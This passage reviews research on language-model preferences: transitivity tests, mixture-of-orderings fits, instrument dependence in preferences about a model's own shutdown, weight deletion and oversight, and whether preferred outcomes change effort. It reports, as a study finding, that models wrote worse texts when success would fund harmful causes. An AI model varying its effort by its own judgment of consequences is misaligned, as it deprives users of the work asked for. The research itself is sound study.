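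Wang and colleagues also checked whether coherence increases with capability. On the questions, cycles were rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67. The correlation weakened to −0.60 when they excluded models with strong order bias. On the job tasks, the correlation among the remaining 13 models was only −0.25 (p = 0.42), so the trend there may come largely from weak models with strong order bias.

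They still prefer the results for all 20 models because they consider a cycle incoherent whether it comes from order bias or inconsistent values. That is reasonable for describing a model's answers, but less so for describing the preferences behind them. A model that always picks the first option will produce cycles 25% of the time under random order, however consistent its underlying scores are.

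### Task preferences in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes a system card with each major model, reporting its test results. Wang and colleagues note that the cards for Claude 4, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 include the models' preferences between tasks. The cards cover only Claude models and five task properties: helpfulness, harmlessness, difficulty, agency and urgency.

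According to *Task Preferences*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview's card, Anthropic compared 3,600 synthetic tasks in pairs. The card reports how strongly the model's preferences correlate with each property of the tasks. Helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty were the best predictors of preference in all the models tested. The correlation with difficulty was strongest in Mythos Preview, which was also the first model with a significant preference for agency, meaning complex tasks that leave it free to explore.

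One advantage of comparing models by correlations rather than raw scores is that stretching or compressing all of a model's scores by the same factor leaves its correlations unchanged. A difference in temperature alone would therefore not make one model look more attracted to difficult tasks. Noise does weaken correlations, so a new model could show a significant preference for agency either because its preference is stronger or because its choices are more consistent. Difficult tasks may also give the model more freedom, in which case the correlations with difficulty and agency would partly measure the same preference.

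Anthropic has continued these tests, and the contents list of *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, a commentary on the card for Claude Opus 4.8, includes a section on task preferences. In *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's welfare assessments in general because a model's answers about itself depend heavily on the circumstances of the conversation. He worries that Anthropic may mistake the answers a model gives in an obvious welfare assessment for its true ones. Choices between ordinary tasks are probably less affected by this problem than interviews about a model's feelings, but a card that uses one procedure cannot show how much the results would change under a different one.

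### Whether one ordering can explain the choices

All of these studies give each option one score, or one average value. Chawla and colleagues tested whether any single ordering could produce the choices of their seven models. They used strong stochastic transitivity, the rule that if a model prefers A to B and B to C, its preference for A over C must be at least as strong as the stronger of the other two.

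1. Calculate each item's average win rate against all the others, and sort the items by it.
2. Take three items i, j and k in that order. Calculate by how much P(i over k) falls short of the larger of P(i over j) and P(j over k). If it does not fall short, record zero.
3. Average this deficit over all sets of three.
4. Estimate a curve that turns a gap between two items into a win probability, without assuming its shape.
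5. Simulate many sets of choices from the curve and calculate their deficits. These show how large a deficit chance could produce under a single ordering.

For example, suppose X beats Y 80% of the time, Y beats Z 80% of the time, and Z beats X 60% of the time. Their average win rates are 60%, 50% and 40%, so the order is X, Y, Z. X should beat Z at least 80% of the time but does so only 40% of the time, which gives a deficit of 0.4.

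The observed deficits were significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly all combinations of model and dataset. In the car dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers then repeated the test within each combination of wording and presentation order. The result was significant in every case, so they conclude that neither wording nor order explains the violations.

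This control does not work as intended for order bias. If each pair appears in only one order, the order offset stays in the data at full size. For example, with the four invented tasks and b = 1.5, summarizing could be listed before both debugging and the poem, and debugging before the poem. The model then chooses summarizing over debugging, debugging over the poem, and the poem over summarizing, each 62% of the time. These choices form a cycle, although the underlying scores form a single ordering.

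Pooling the two orders prevents this if the offset is constant. The first version of the test pooled the orders, but it also pooled the four wordings, which might produce different rankings. A better control would pool the orders within each wording. It would also swap the letters within each pair, because pooling the orders does not remove a bias towards certain letters.

The test also assumes that choices are equally noisy for all items. In Thurstone's model with separate variances, choices based on a single ordering can still fail the test, but the majority choices cannot form a cycle like the one in the car dilemma. Such cycles are therefore stronger evidence against a single ordering than the average deficit, which also counts violations without a cycle.

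Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several orderings and follows different ones on different occasions. Three consistent orderings are enough to create a cycle. If a model follows X–Y–Z, Y–Z–X and Z–X–Y equally often, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each two thirds of the time.

Their mixture model first draws ordering k with probability π_k and then makes the choice with probability

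P(i over j) = α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(s_ik − s_jk).

Here s_ik is the score of item i in ordering k, and α_k is the probability of choosing at random. To summarize how many orderings a model uses, the researchers calculate

effective number = exp(−Σ π_k ln π_k).

This equals 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 3 if three have equal weight. Human answers to the car dilemma split into orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of 2.6. The results for the language models were:

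| Model | Car dilemma | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

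An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge well. The researchers allowed at most five orderings, and this cap may have limited the values near 5. In simulations, the method recovered up to four orderings well but became less reliable with five.

Eight of the 28 fits needed only one ordering, even though the test within fixed wording and order had found significant violations in every case. Violations alone therefore don't prove that there are several orderings. Something else, such as order bias or unequal noise, must explain the violations in those eight fits and may contribute to those in the others.

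Prediction provides the stronger evidence. Chawla and colleagues left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on those pairs. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with the largest gains on half-lives and the car dilemma. The gains were small or absent on jokes and populations, even though some models had a high effective number of orderings there. So a high effective number by itself is weak evidence that the mixture predicts better.

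Extra orderings do not always represent values. Ranking cities by population has a correct answer, yet four models' choices took more than two orderings to fit. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. The researchers interpret this as confusion about particular cities.

In the car dilemma, some models' orderings are easier to interpret than others. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering, which protected children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals. It resembled the largest human ordering (correlation 0.68). The second human ordering did the reverse and protected people of high status. Gemma 3 12B had two orderings, neither of which matched either human ordering.

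These results are compatible with the good fits that Mazeika and colleagues report. Their accuracy measure checks only whether the fitted values predict the more frequent choice in each pair, so a ranking can score well even if the choice rates violate strong stochastic transitivity. They also found that coherence increased with model capability, and the seven models here are fairly small. Their 500 outcomes range from a free kayak to a devastating asteroid, and such large differences make cycles less likely than they are among 50 jokes.

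### The same outcomes through five instruments

A ranking can fit a model's choices well and still hold only for one way of asking. Hung tested this by presenting eight models with 15 outcomes, using five kinds of prompt with five repetitions each. The outcomes concern the model itself and include shutdown, deletion of its weights, repetitive work and human oversight.

The first of the five instruments was the forced choice of Mazeika and colleagues. In the second, the researcher asked the model to predict such a choice. The third and fourth were ramps, in which the researcher told the model to collect as many points as possible, attached a penalty to one of the options, and recorded how severe the penalty had to be before the model gave up the points. One ramp described severity in numbers and the other in words. In the fifth, the researcher asked the model directly how much of one outcome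 it would exchange for another.

Hung standardized the scores from each instrument and divided their variance into parts:

| Part of the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Ranking shared by all models and instruments | 17.9% |
| Ranking shared by all models under one instrument | 29.7% |
| A model's own ranking, the same under every instrument | 2.7% |
| A model's own ranking under one instrument | 18.6% |
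| Differences between repetitions | 31.1% |

The main result uses only the two parts of the variance that distinguish one model from another, and 87.6% of their total depends on the instrument. In 200 simulated studies with no instrument effect, the same calculation gave 27.8% on average and at most 44.2%.

Hung also calculated a generalizability coefficient, which estimates how much of the variation in a model's measured ranking would reappear with new instruments and repetitions. With I instruments and R repetitions, it is

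G = M ÷ [M + T/I + E/(I × R)],

where M = 0.0279 is the variance of the model's own ranking that all instruments share, T = 0.1963 is the variance specific to a model and instrument, and E = 0.3279 is the variance between repetitions. Five instruments and five repetitions give 0.348. One instrument and one repetition give 0.051.

Even unlimited repetitions with one instrument would raise the coefficient to only 0.0279/(0.0279 + 0.1963), or 0.124. Hung estimates that reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would require about 38 instruments.

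Similar instruments gave similar results. Averaged over models, the forced choice and the prediction of that choice correlated at 0.99, and the two ramps correlated at 0.86. The forced choice's average correlation with the ramps was 0.01 for the ramp in numbers and −0.29 for the ramp in words. Hung cannot rule out a sign error in the ramp in words, which would explain the negative correlation but not the one near zero.

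The strongest objection to the 87.6% figure is that it measures how well the instruments tell models apart. If every model had exactly the same stable ranking, there would be no differences between models for the instruments to agree on, and any remaining inconsistency would push the figure towards 100%. The five models were in fact similar, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95. But this similarity would not explain why the instruments disagree about the average ranking. The 29.7% in the table and the near-zero correlation between forced choice and the ramp in numbers show that much of the ranking changes with the instrument even when the models agree.

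The instruments may also measure different things. A ramp measures how a model weighs an outcome against an instruction to collect points, so a very obedient model might accept almost any outcome. A forced choice contains no such instruction. If so, each ranking could describe a real tendency without describing the model's preferences in general.

The analysis needs a score in every cell, so it excludes three models. Hermes 3 gave usable answers to only 37.1% of the questions. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 63.3% and refused 18.4%, and it gave an exchange rate of zero every time Hung could score its answer. Llama 3.1 70B answered 91.1% but still had cells without a score. The results therefore cover five models that usually comply, but not Claude, whose developer publishes preference results.

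Hung kept Gemini 3.1 Pro in the analysis even though 96% of its exchange rates were also zero. Standardizing nearly identical scores magnifies the few differences between them, which may be mostly noise. This cannot explain the whole result, because the share stayed between 81.3% and 93.4% whichever single instrument Hung left out.

The coefficient also varied widely around this average. It was 0.894 for human oversight, above 0.7 for criticism and for the properties of a successor model, and zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation and memory between conversations. Fifteen outcomes about an AI system's own situation are a narrow sample. Rankings of films or everyday tasks might hold up better, but Hung's results don't cover them.

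### Whether a preferred outcome makes a model try harder

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models do better work when that work leads to an outcome they prefer. They first fitted rankings for seven models in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and political policies. On average, the rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

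The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking, depending on the version of the prompt. Three language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcomes, and they compared each pair of texts in both orders.

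The researchers also changed the prompt in other ways, to check that the models could write better or worse texts and that the judges would notice. Ties are left out of the win rates:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urged to make an effort or not | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
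| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome made no detectable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while urging the model to make an effort helped in 25. The interval for the average allows an advantage of less than 4 percentage points from the preferred outcome, compared with 27 from the effort instruction.

Zhou and Ackerman also ruled out some simpler explanations. A larger gap between the two outcomes did not increase the difference in quality, and neither did letting the models reason before writing the essays. The effort instruction improved quality over the baseline while the preferred outcomes did not, so the models were capable of writing better texts.

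The result for harmful causes complicates their conclusion. Models wrote worse texts when success would fund something harmful, so a promised consequence can affect the quality of their work. The researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained models to reject, rather than taking them from each model's ranking. If a trained aversion counts as a preference, at least one kind of preference influences effort. In three of the four domains, even the low-ranked outcomes saved lives, so the model had no comparable reason to reduce its effort.

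A model may also treat the sponsor's promise as fiction, or it may have learned that the quality of its work should not depend on who benefits. A translator can prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both. The null result is good evidence that higher-ranked outcomes do not act as rewards for effort, but weaker evidence that the rankings have no influence at all. The researchers did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost.

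Zhou and Ackerman infer that preferences that seem misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. That holds for harm that would require extra effort, but a biased decision requires none. They report that in an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. A ranking fitted to a model's choices has a better chance of predicting its behaviour when the task is itself a choice, such as recommending a charity or selecting an investment.
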